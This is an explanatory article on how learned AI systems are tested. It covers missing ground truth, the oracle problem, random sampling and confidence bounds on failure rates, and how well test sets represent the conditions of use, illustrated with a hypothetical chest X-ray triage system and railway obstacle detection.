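# Testing as a proxy for correctness in AI systems: representative test sets and missing ground truth

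## What testing a learned system involves

Software testing means running a program on selected inputs and comparing its behaviour with what its makers intended. In ordinary software, a specification defines the intended behaviour for each input the program may receive. For example, a payroll program must deduct tax at published rates, so a tester can check its figures by hand.

A learned system has no such statement. Engineers use machine learning for tasks that people can do but cannot reduce to rules, such as recognising a pedestrian in a video frame. They collect examples, and an algorithm adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs come close to the answers recorded for those examples. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aviation, railway and car industries, points out that data therefore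 determine a learned component's behaviour, rather than instructions as in a classical one. Ordinary tests are still useful for the code around the parameters. They can check that the arithmetic does not overflow, or that a function inside the network computes what its definition requires, but a network can pass every such check and still mistake a pedestrian for a lamp post.

### Cases, labels and expected inputs

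A hypothetical X-ray triage system marks each chest X-ray that a hospital takes as urgent or routine, and radiologists then look at the urgent ones first. Its developer began with several years of old X-rays, each with a *label*, which is the recorded answer for that case. Here the label is "urgent" or "routine", as entered by a radiologist, and it may be wrong. The X-rays and labels the system learned from are its *training data*.

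To find out how well the finished system works, the developer runs it on a *test set*, a collection of inputs with their correct answers where known. An input and its expected answer form a *test case*. An input with no available correct answer is an *unlabelled case*. *Accuracy* is the share of cases with a known answer that the system answers correctly.

The test set has to be *held out*, meaning that none of its cases appear in the training data. A system can do well on images it was trained on by reproducing their labels, so its score on them doesn't show how well it would do on new patients. *Leakage* occurs when information about the test cases reaches the system or its developers beforehand. Large language models are especially exposed to leakage because published test questions can end up in the vast collections of text they learn from. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards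 and Technology (NIST) launched an evaluation programme that withholds its test data from developers to avoid leakage, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

A hospital tests a triage system to learn how well it will work on the *expected inputs*, which are the X-rays it will receive in use, with each kind as frequent as it is there. An emergency department takes many X-rays of collapsed lungs and many that are blurred because the patient could not hold still, while a screening clinic takes few of either. The developer may also provide a statement, which engineers call the *operational design domain*, of the conditions under which the system is meant to work, such as adults only and certain makes of scanner.

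### What a pass says about the next input

*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives the classic statement of what tests can establish, which is that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Dijkstra's example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform practically none of those multiplications in its working life, but it had to be right on every one because nobody knew in advance which ones its users would ask for. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can only test a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical multiplications.

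The slogan has exceptions. If a set of inputs is small enough to test in full, passing every test proves the program correct on that set, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* observes. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (Howden, 1978) describes other situations in which tests amount to a formal proof. Neither exception applies to the triage system. There are 256<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible greyscale images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with 256 shades, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Most of these images are meaningless speckle, but no one can specify which are chest X-rays.

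Dijkstra's own remedy was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. Testers of ordinary software do a modest version of this. Suppose a program charges a flat fee for parcels under two kilograms and a rate per kilogram above that. Parcels of 1 and 1.2 kilograms run through the same lines of code, so a correct fee for one is good evidence about the other, and the tester can try a heavier parcel next. Inputs that a tester may treat alike for this reason form an *equivalence class*. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) states the underlying assumption that, of the inputs that cover the same part of the source code, either all cause a failure or none do. This assumption can fail even in ordinary code (a line that divides by *x* − 7 breaks only when *x* is 7), but it gives testers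 a reason to count the lines, branches or paths that their tests have covered, and to find a high count reassuring.

Almost every image sets off the same multiplications and additions in a neural network, in the same order, and only the numbers differ. A single X-ray may therefore cover all of the code. As Delseny and colleagues note, counting instructions, decisions or paths tells a tester little about whether the component behaves correctly. Equivalence classes are also extremely hard to define when the input is a grid of pixels. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) describes an image classifier, distributed with the machine-learning library PyTorch, that correctly identified a photograph of a white shark but labelled it a washbasin when the photograph was flipped left to right. The two pictures show the same thing to a person, and any sensible tester would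 have put them in one class.

A pass on one image is still some evidence about similar images. Networks treat most similar inputs similarly, or they would be useless outside their training data. But the tester has no boundary within which this is certain to hold.

Researchers have tried to use a network's internal activity to sort inputs into equivalence classes. *DeepTest* (2017), a method for testing the networks that steer self-driving cars, relied on *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units that the test inputs activate beyond some threshold. It assumed that inputs with similar coverage belong to the same class, and it generated driving scenes to increase coverage. However, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks* later reported that test suites with higher coverage found fewer defects and contained inputs that were less natural. Across four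 datasets and five networks, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no correlation between the coverage measures they tried and the faults that natural images revealed, though a measure of how varied the images were did better. Some earlier studies had found a link, but they used adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to make the network fail.

Researchers are still looking for a better measure and have not agreed on one. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026) examined Neural Coverage, a leading recent criterion, and objected that its score can depend on the order in which the tests are run and can fall when a test is added, both of which break basic rules for any coverage score. Testers of learned systems still have no equivalent of grouping inputs by the path they follow through a program.

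### The oracle problem

In the cases so far, the tester could recognise a wrong answer. That requires a *test oracle*, any means of deciding whether an output is correct. William Howden introduced the term in 1978. His later definition lists the forms an oracle can take: tables, values worked out by hand, simulated results, and informal descriptions of the requirements. The software tester Michael Bolton quotes this definition in *Oracles Are About Problems, Not Correctness* (2015) on his site DevelopSense.

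*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, gives the standard formal account of oracles and their quality. An oracle is a function that accepts or rejects what the system did in a test, though it may return no verdict for some tests. The paper compares it with an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer. A real oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right. In general no oracle can be both. When the oracle for the triage system is one radiologist's opinion, it is unsound if she approves a mistaken "routine" and incomplete if she rejects a correct "urgent".

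Barr and colleagues call their ideal oracle the *ground truth* and add that it is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases. Developers use the term more loosely for the answer they treat as correct for a given input, which is also its usual meaning in reports of test results. The accuracy of that answer depends on where the developer got it. The *reference standard* is the best available method of establishing the answer, applied independently of the system under test. For a suspected collapsed lung, it might be a CT scan, which shows the chest in far more detail than an X-ray.

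The *oracle problem* arises when no one can determine the right output, or can't do so without unreasonable effort. It is older than machine learning. If a program computes something nobody has computed before, there is no table of answers to check it against. In *On Testing Nontestable Programs*, Elaine Weyuker pointed out that a tester of such a program can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. DevelopSense gives the example of the cosine function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 must be wrong. The flipped shark is a similar case, since the two answers cannot both be right. Metamorphic testing is based on relations of this kind. But partial checks catch only some errors, and an output of 0.3 would pass the cosine check even if it were wrong.

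The oracle problem, an awkward special case in conventional software testing, is normal with learned systems. According to the AI Standards Hub, the international technical report on testing AI-based systems, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, treats it as the main challenge. Part of the difficulty is circular, because a tester needs an automatic oracle to check millions of outputs, but an oracle that could tell an urgent X-ray from a routine one would itself be a triage system. Delseny and colleagues make the same point about machine learning in general and mention one way around it. If a simulator draws a stop sign, the tester knows that the image shows a stop sign and needs no further oracle, though it is then uncertain whether the simulated street resembles a real one.

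Exact oracles exist for some learned systems. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes tests of a language model that answers questions about a formally defined decision process. A model checker, a program that computes the properties of such a process exactly, supplies the right answers. It can't do the same for chest X-rays because they have no formal definition.

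In practice, developers fall back on labels. Seca (2021) writes in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* that in machine learning the oracle is the data. Labels can be noisy, and they can also be ambiguous in ways that more careful labelling would not fix. Seca gives the example of a picture of a bucket of oranges, where a model that must name the most prominent object could reasonably answer "bucket" or "oranges". Some X-rays raise a similar problem, because competent radiologists disagree on how much fluid around a lung makes a case urgent. These borderline X-rays may have no single right answer, whereas a patient who moved away before anyone could confirm the diagnosis did have a condition that nobody recorded.

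### What an accuracy figure assumes

Suppose the developer of the triage system tests it on 10,000 cases and shows 500 of them, the *disclosed subset*, to a hospital that is thinking of buying it. Of these cases, 450 have a confirmed answer and 50 do not. The system is right on 432 of the 450, so the developer reports an accuracy of 96%.

The 96% is calculated correctly, but it describes only 450 images that someone has already dealt with. The hospital wants to know how often the system will be right about its own patients next year. To use the figure as evidence about those patients, the hospital has to infer from disclosed cases to all cases, from tested inputs to untested ones, and from recorded labels to the truth.

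Whether the hospital can generalize from the 500 disclosed cases to all 10,000 depends on how the developer chose them. A random draw made before anyone saw the results would support generalizing. A developer who chose after seeing the results could have left most of the errors among the 9,500 undisclosed cases, and even one who honestly wanted to show clear, readable images would bias the figure upwards. The hospital could not detect either kind of selection by checking the disclosed images one at a time, because the selection doesn't show in any single image.

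Even with all 10,000 results, the hospital would still have to infer how the system performs on untested inputs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the margins of uncertainty for language models on a set of science questions are wider for generalized accuracy, and some pairs of models that differ significantly on the fixed questions do not differ significantly on the wider population. Evaluators often report one number without specifying which of the two they mean.

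That definition depends on what "similar" means. A test set is *representative* of a named population if it contains each kind of input in the same proportion as the population does. It is *complete* if it contains every relevant kind, in any proportion. A test set that matches one city hospital perfectly may have the wrong proportions for a rural clinic, and it may contain no images from the clinic's portable scanner. Such a difference between the data used to develop and test a system and the data it meets later is a *distribution shift*. A confidence bound, the usual statistical allowance for random sampling error, does not account for it.

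How closely the 96% measures correctness depends on how the 450 answers were confirmed. If a CT scan settled each one, the figure is close to a measure of correctness. If a second radiologist looked at the same X-ray and concurred, it measures *agreement*, how often the system matches a comparison method that may itself be wrong. Wrong labels can push the figure either way. They lower it when a correct output is counted as a mistake, and raise it when the system makes the same error as the label. A system that learned from the same radiologists who labelled the test set may share their blind spots, which makes such shared errors more likely. The developer also left the 50 cases without a confirmed answer out of the division, in effect assuming that the system does as well on them as on the rest, although an X-ray may lack a confirmed answer because it was hard to read.

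If one of these inferences is weak, strength in the others does not make up for it. Ten thousand images with flawless labels, all disclosed, would be little help in predicting how well the system works with the rural clinic's portable scanner. A test on a perfectly random sample of the clinic's own patients would be no more reliable than the sample's labels.

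## The case for random sampling from a defined field of use

A hospital that relies on a tested triage system has to infer from its results on the test X-rays how it will perform on new ones. Opinion pollsters make the same kind of inference when they question a thousand people to estimate the views of a country. It works if they choose the people at random, because they can then use probability theory to calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that random sampling is the only sound basis for claims that a learned system works. They wrote while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. They complained that the draft required a great deal of documentation but set no testable level of quality.

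Nessler and colleagues note that slight changes in the starting values of a model's millions or billions of parameters can lead to a very different result after training. Nobody can work out beforehand what the finished model will do, and it may get one input wrong even though it handles those around it well. They imagine a knife built this way, trained on apples, broccoli and watermelons, which turns out to be useless on one variety of apple and squashes crooked cucumbers. A buyer needs to know how often the knife fails when someone prepares a meal in a private European kitchen, not just that it is intended for vegetables. The failure rate would probably be different in a restaurant or in a household in China. On this view, a claim of correctness is a claim about the rate of failure in a named field of use. Testers can check it by trying the system on random cases from that field and counting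 the failures, much as researchers measure a drug's efficacy in a randomised trial.

### The three requirements

The first requirement is a definition of the field of use precise enough to sample from. No one can write down the probability of every possible X-ray, so Nessler and colleagues ask for a verbal description of how a person could draw one case at a time, at least in theory. They call the result the *technical distribution*. For the triage system, the procedure might be to list every chest X-ray that twelve named hospitals took of an adult last year, and to pick from the list at random. Picking a random day first, and then a random X-ray from that day, would make X-rays from quiet days more likely to be selected, which defines a different population and possibly a different failure rate. The description also has to cover anything else that could affect the result, such as the specification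 of the X-ray machine, how staff position the patients, and the patients' ethnicity.

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a later white paper by the same three authors and others, uses an example to show why the sampling procedure matters. A camera system looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% are red. In a simple random sample, an accuracy of 80% could mean that the system judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. In a sample with equal numbers of each colour, the same 80% guarantees an accuracy of at least 60% on the red parts. A buyer therefore can't interpret the figure without knowing how the tester sampled. The white paper also acknowledges that people will read a verbal description in slightly different ways. Following a standard from product liability law, it defines the field of use as what an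 average informed user would understand by the description.

The second requirement is a minimum performance derived from risk. In conventional engineering, a risk analysis usually takes the likelihood of a component's failure as given. For a learned system, Nessler and colleagues treat that likelihood as a target, which the developer sets according to how much harm a failure would do. If the triage system marks a collapsed lung as routine, the patient could die, while marking a healthy chest as urgent wastes a few minutes of a radiologist's time, so the two errors need different limits. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, would have regulators and developers publish the acceptable failure probability in advance, so that users know how much risk remains in a certified system.

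The third requirement is to test the finished model against those limits on cases drawn independently and at random from the technical distribution. There must be no leakage, whether through correlations with the training data or through what the engineers know.

Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells certification of AI systems, and the other two authors work at institutes that helped develop its audit catalogue. The 2023 paper therefore calls for the law to require a kind of assessment that the company already offers. TÜV AUSTRIA's *EU AI Act*, a statement on its website, makes the same three demands and promotes the company's test method. Anyone can check the mathematics, but outsiders have less to go on in judging how well the audits work, because the full catalogue is not public, as *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out.

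### The argument against fixed test sets

Researchers compare learning methods on benchmarks, which are public test sets that stay the same for years. Nessler and colleagues accept this because the aim is to see which method does better under identical conditions, but they object to certifying products in the same way. A pass would be worth money, and developers are free to build their training data with any trick that improves the product, a freedom Nessler and colleagues defend. No one could then rule out that information about the fixed cases had influenced training. This could happen without cheating, since an engineer may remember what kinds of image an earlier version got wrong. Nessler and colleagues therefore want the tester to draw the sample after training has finished, when the cases can no longer influence the model. They consider the draft Act's phrase "sufficiently representative"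 meaningless without such a sample.

A test set drawn at random before training and kept sealed until the model is final gives the same statistical guarantee, for the population it came from, as one drawn after training. A later draw is easier for an outsider to verify, because relying on a sealed set means trusting whoever keeps it. Schweighofer and colleagues seem to accept sealed sets, since they ask for held-out test data that the development team cannot inspect.

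Fresh samples have drawbacks too. Every new model needs newly labelled cases, and a buyer can compare two products less precisely if they were tested on different cases. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Position Paper EU AI ACT* (2023) criticises the definition of representative data then under discussion because it would let different testing organisations reach different assessments. Random sampling doesn't remove such disagreements, because a system can pass on one properly drawn sample and fail on another, but it does allow a tester to calculate how likely that is.

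### What a sample of a given size can show

Suppose that a system fails on a share *p* of its field of use. The chance that it gets through *n* independent random cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If this chance is below 5%, a faultless test would be surprising, and the tester can reject that value of *p*. The largest value that the tester can't reject is the upper 95% confidence bound:

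*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or about 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. If the triage system makes no serious errors in 500 random cases, the bound is 0.6%. A hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays a day could still see more than one serious error a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 500 cases are too few to show it. The 95% means that the method sets the bound too low in at most one test in twenty, not that this system has a 95% probability of meeting the bound.

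When the system makes errors, the *Clopper–Pearson* (exact binomial) method extends the same reasoning. It finds the failure rate at which the observed number of errors, or fewer, would have a 5% probability. In the earlier example, the triage system was wrong on 18 of 450 cases. If those cases were a random sample, the upper bound on its error rate would be 5.9%, so the developer could claim an accuracy of at least 94.1% rather than the observed 96%.

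*Hoeffding's inequality* gives a simpler but looser bound. The probability that the true rate exceeds the observed rate by more than *t* is at most e<sup>−2*nt*²</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives *t* = √(ln 20 / 2*n*), which is 5.8 percentage points for 450 cases and lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 90.2%. The inequality also works for scores between 0 and 1, such as partial marks, where the binomial method doesn't apply. But it doesn't use the fact that the rate of rare failures varies little from sample to sample, so after 500 faultless cases the bound on the failure rate is still 5.5%. The table gives the number of cases needed for 95% confidence, to three significant figures.

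| Failure rate to rule out | No failures, exact method | One failure, exact method | No failures, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 150 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 150 million |

A system that only just meets its requirement will usually fail such a test. A system with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 285,000. Schweighofer and colleagues show the same effect with a required accuracy of 90%. A system that is right on 94 of 100 cases does not pass, because a system with an accuracy of only 90% would do at least that well about 12% of the time. With 188 right out of 200, also 94%, that probability drops to about 3% and the system passes.

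A system can have a low overall failure rate and still fail often on a rare kind of case. If 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, a random sample of 500 contains about ten of them, and ten correct answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on collapsed lungs. Nessler and colleagues allow a tester to sample critical regions more often and adjust the performance measure accordingly. If the system made no errors on 300 cases of collapsed lung, the bound for that group would fall to 1%, so missed collapsed lungs would make up at most 0.02% of all X-rays. Showing this with a simple random sample would take about 15,000 X-rays.

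However, the tester must know beforehand which groups matter and be able to find them without the system's help. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, criticise another statistical method for assuming complete and representative data, because a tester who assumes this can't discover an imbalance. Their criticism also applies to a badly defined field of use, such as one that leaves out the rural clinic's portable scanner.

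### Very low failure rates

Engineers of safety-critical software encountered the limits of random testing long before machine learning was common. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

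Fixing bugs during testing brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up early and testers then spend longer and longer finding rarer ones. In the data of Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a military-style command and control program had to run for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure to reach the first level listed, and 70 times to reach the last and highest. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method existed for validating such extreme requirements in complex software. The requirements are still reasonable, since a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

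In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, their developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The test requires so many miles because deaths are rare. Drivers caused about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the equivalent test for injuries would need only about 3.9 million miles.

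Butler and Finelli describe an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. In theory, a system that receives one input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second could meet their billionth-level requirement in 16 days of testing. A triage system is closer to this exception than to a flight controller, because a computer can classify a year's X-rays in a short time. However, someone also has to establish whether each answer is right. If 1% of the labels in a test of 30,000 X-rays were wrong, the test would contain about 300 labeling errors, when the tester is trying to rule out as few as three errors by the system.

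When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they reported a similar change in conventional software. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the remaining doubt concerned the test equipment and the oracle. They also deny having set a universal numerical limit, which some readers believed they had done. What a developer can show depends on the system, the evidence available and the level of confidence required. If the evidence falls short, they would rather see an openly political decision about acceptable risk than a technical claim that goes beyond the evidence.

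Nessler and colleagues answer the objection about effort by saying that the effort is unavoidable for many applications. They allow some synthetic cases, but only if a precise mathematical argument supports their use in the given application. This is a fair reply for the triage system, where a few thousand well-labelled cases would rule out a useful range of failure rates, but it does little to answer the objection for a flight controller. Schweighofer and colleagues go further and call it an illusion that performance tests alone could settle the risks of an AI system. Their audit also examines how the developer collected data, trained the model and plans to monitor it. Such evidence may justify more confidence, but no formula converts it into a failure rate. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that even expensive analyses supporting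 very low accident probabilities often prove wrong.

### Dependent cases

These formulas all assume that cases are independent. Suppose the 500 X-rays come from 100 patients, with five images each. If the system is always either right on all of a patient's images or wrong on all of them, the test is no more informative than one with 100 images, and the bound if it finds no errors is 3% instead of 0.6%. When results are only partly dependent, statisticians often divide the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of images per patient and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 500 images are equivalent to about 167 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1.8%.

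Thousands of X-rays from twelve hospitals can support a precise claim about those twelve. For a claim about hospitals in general, the effective sample size may be closer to twelve than to the number of X-rays. Even if a tester chose the twelve at random and found the system adequate in all of them, the system could still be inadequate in up to 22% of hospitals, at 95% confidence.

Dependence between the test cases and the training data causes a different problem, because it makes the score itself too high. Schweighofer and colleagues describe this problem in CheXNet, which detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers used 112,120 images from 30,805 patients and split them at random, so some patients had images in both the training data and the data for checking the model. The model could recognise features of individual patients. It performed worse when the developers later kept each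 patient's images in the same set. The white paper's auditors have seen the same mistake with frames from a single video.

The usual remedy is to sample patients or hospitals first, then images within them, and to calculate the uncertainty accordingly. Nessler and colleagues permit controlled departures from independence if, as with synthetic cases, there is a mathematical justification for the particular application.

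### Repeated use of one test set

Suppose a developer builds twenty versions of the triage system, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 450 cases. If their errors are unrelated, the highest-scoring version will score about 92.6% on average, by luck. If the developer then picks this version and reports its score, the report will overstate its accuracy. The overstatement is smaller when the versions fail on the same cases, as real versions of one system tend to, and when the test set is larger.

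The best-known measurements of overfitting to reused test cases come from research benchmarks, and they show less of it than the theory might suggest. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had been using for about a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one benchmark and by 11 to 14 on the other. But models that did better on the old tests also did better on the new ones, by an even larger margin. If overfitting to the old cases had caused the drop, the latest models should have lost much of their lead. The researchers suspected that the new images were slightly harder. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than a hundred public competitions.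 They compared scores on cases that entrants had tested against repeatedly with scores on cases used only once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

These findings weaken the claim that reusing a test set must ruin it, but they don't show that reuse is safe for certification, where a sample may be much smaller and a difference of half a percentage point may decide whether a product passes. The new image sets also support Nessler and colleagues on the need to define the field of use precisely. Researchers who tried to copy a sampling procedure still ended up with a population on which accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower, so a vague definition could do more harm than reuse.

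Schweighofer and colleagues now treat repeated testing as a problem that a tester can correct for. If twenty inadequate models each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted chance of wrongly passing a model by the number of tests, which here reduces it to 0.25% for each. For a model that makes no errors in *n* test cases, the upper bound on its error rate then rises from about 3/*n* to about 6/*n*, so the tester needs only about twice as many cases to keep the same bound across twenty attempts.

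For products that developers update over time, the white paper recommends methods that test the versions in order. In the *fallback procedure*, the tester divides the 5% among the planned versions beforehand, for example as 3%, 1% and 1%. The tester then tests the first version at 3%. If it passes, its share carries over and the second version is tested at 4%; otherwise, the second is tested at its own 1%.

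Such corrections depend on what the developer learns from each test. If the tester reports only "fail" until a version passes, the developer could have written down the whole series of attempts in advance, so the correction only needs to count the attempts. If the developer sees which X-rays the system got wrong, the next version can be fitted to those images. Its result on them then no longer indicates how it would do on others, and the tester needs new cases.

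## The case for matching the test set to a model of the operating conditions

Testers can sample X-rays at random from hospital records, but there is no list of the situations a driverless train will meet in its first year, so nobody can sample them at random before the train enters service. Engineers in rail, aviation and driving therefore often start by describing the operating conditions and estimating how often each will occur. They then try to show that the test set is complete and representative, meaning that it contains every relevant condition in about the right proportion.

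A system's failure rate depends on how often it receives each kind of input. A trained model that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input, so the only randomness is in which inputs it receives. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a model's probability of failure as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots of no-entry signs on an airfield. Its safety target assumes that an aircraft passes two signs per flight on average. If the average were four, the system could miss only half as large a share of signs for the same risk.

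The operational design domain limits these conditions, for example by excluding snow. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a list of factors, such as speed and altitude, with their permitted ranges, and a set of links between them, such as the effect of the weather on an aircraft's landing speed. A system may also meet conditions outside its design domain, as when a car designed for dry roads gets caught in a storm. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard ISO 34503 calls the conditions a vehicle may really encounter its *target operational domain*. The paper compares a test set only with conditions that belong to both domains, so a test set could be highly representative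 by this paper's measure even if it contained no storms.

### From a list of factors to a test set

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes the procedure for a system that detects obstacles on railway tracks. The engineers first list the factors that might matter, such as the type of line, its curves and signals, the weather, and people or vehicles near the track. They then divide each factor into classes. Curves range from gentle to tight, for example, and the distance to a signal from short to very long. Combining one class from every factor gives a *category* of situation, such as a tight left-hand curve on a regional line, in rain, with a stop signal close ahead.

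Learned systems lack the firm equivalence classes of ordinary software. Wiesbrock therefore proposes a weaker criterion, under which engineers keep dividing the operating conditions into categories until the system is about equally likely to fail on any two cases in the same category. He concedes that hardly anyone could do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the model of the operating conditions as fine-grained as possible.

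Engineers must next estimate how often each category occurs. Frequencies for single factors are not enough, because the factors are correlated. High-speed lines have no tight curves, and thunderstorms bring both lightning and strong wind. Engineers often record such links in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which factors depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each dependence. In a large model the tables become unmanageable, because adding one class of weather can change entries throughout. With Wiesbrock's method, engineers specify only how common each class is overall and simple functions that describe the links, and an algorithm calculates the tables.

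The tester then counts the test cases in each category and compares each category's share with its estimate. If a category has too few cases, the tester can collect more, generate some in a simulator, or give the existing ones more weight in the final score. If there is no test set yet, the tester can draw categories at random from the model and find or simulate a case for each.

The customer can also dispute a written model before anyone has labelled an image. A railway company, for example, can object that a tenth of its trains will run at night when the model assumes a hundredth. Wiesbrock suggests using the model as a requirements document, which would partly make up for a learned system's lack of a specification.

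### How the mix of cases changes the score

Wiesbrock uses a system that tells cats from dogs to show what can go wrong without such a model. The system is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker has promised German customers 90% accuracy. Two testers each try it on 1,000 pictures. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94%. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and on pictures in that proportion the system would be right 90.7% of the time. The system therefore meets the promised accuracy, but the second tester would reject it despite scoring every picture correctly.

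*Total variation distance* measures how far apart two such mixes are. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of category *k* in the test set and *q<sub>k</sub>* is its share in use, the distance is

*D* = ½ Σ<sub>*k*</sub> |*p<sub>k</sub>* − *q<sub>k</sub>*|

The distance runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no category in common, and it equals the share of test cases that would have to change category to make the mixes match. For the first tester it is ½(|0.90 − 0.57| + |0.10 − 0.43|) = 0.33, so about 330 of the cats would have to be dogs. For the second it is 0.47. The system is 10 percentage points more accurate on cats than on dogs, so the first tester's 94% is too high by 0.33 × 10 = 3.3 points, and the second tester's 86% is too low by 0.47 × 10 = 4.7 points.

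With more than two categories, the same multiplication gives an upper limit on the error. The test set has too many cases in some categories and too few in others, and the total surplus and the total shortage each equal *D*. The error is largest when all the surplus is in the category where the system does best and all the shortage is in the one where it does worst. It then equals *D* times the gap between those two accuracies. If accuracy varies by 10 points between categories, a distance of 0.05 can shift the score by at most half a point. If accuracy is unknown in some category, the gap could be as large as 100 points and the error as large as 5 points.

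*Reweighting* corrects the score without new pictures. The tester multiplies each result by *q<sub>k</sub>*/*p<sub>k</sub>*, so that each of the first tester's dogs counts as 4.29 pictures and each cat as 0.63. The 85 correct dogs and 855 correct cats then add up to about 907 out of 1,000, which is the true 90.7%. Because the reweighted score depends heavily on only 100 dogs, it is only about as precise as a score from 325 pictures in the true proportions. Reweighting also assumes that the dogs in the test are like the dogs that customers will photograph, so it could not correct the score if the test dogs were all studio portraits.

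No weight helps if the test set contains no dogs at all, so completeness comes first. A tester can correct wrong proportions afterwards, but only if every category contains some cases, and preferably many. A representative sample may be incomplete. If a dangerous situation makes up one in 1,000 cases, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. *Combinatorial testing*, a standard technique for ordinary software, covers many combinations of classes but ignores how common they are, so its raw score is a poor guide to performance in use. The tester can avoid both problems by oversampling rare conditions, as Nessler and colleagues allow, and then reweighting the results.

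As with collapsed lungs, a good overall score can hide a bad result for one group even when the test set has the right proportions. Wiesbrock imagines a rule that a train may fail to detect at most one person in 100 million, and a system that misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but two dark-skinned people in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million and the system seems to meet the rule. He proposes applying the limit to each group separately, with all other factors in the proportions in which they occur for that group.

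### When the real frequencies are uncertain

Wiesbrock could look up the numbers of cats and dogs in Germany, but engineers usually have to estimate real frequencies from limited data. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues address this situation. Their method starts with the engineers' expected frequency for each category and its *strength*, the number of real observations they think it should count as. Suppose the engineers expect fog on 10% of journeys, with a strength of 20, and then record fog on 20 out of 100 journeys. Their combined estimate is (2 + 20)/120, or 18.3%. With a strength of 5, it would be 19.5%. Since nobody knows the right strength, the researchers calculate the distance between the test set and the estimated conditions for a range of strengths, and report the smallest and largest distances as an interval. A wide interval means the distance depends heavily on the engineers'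 expectations and they need more data.

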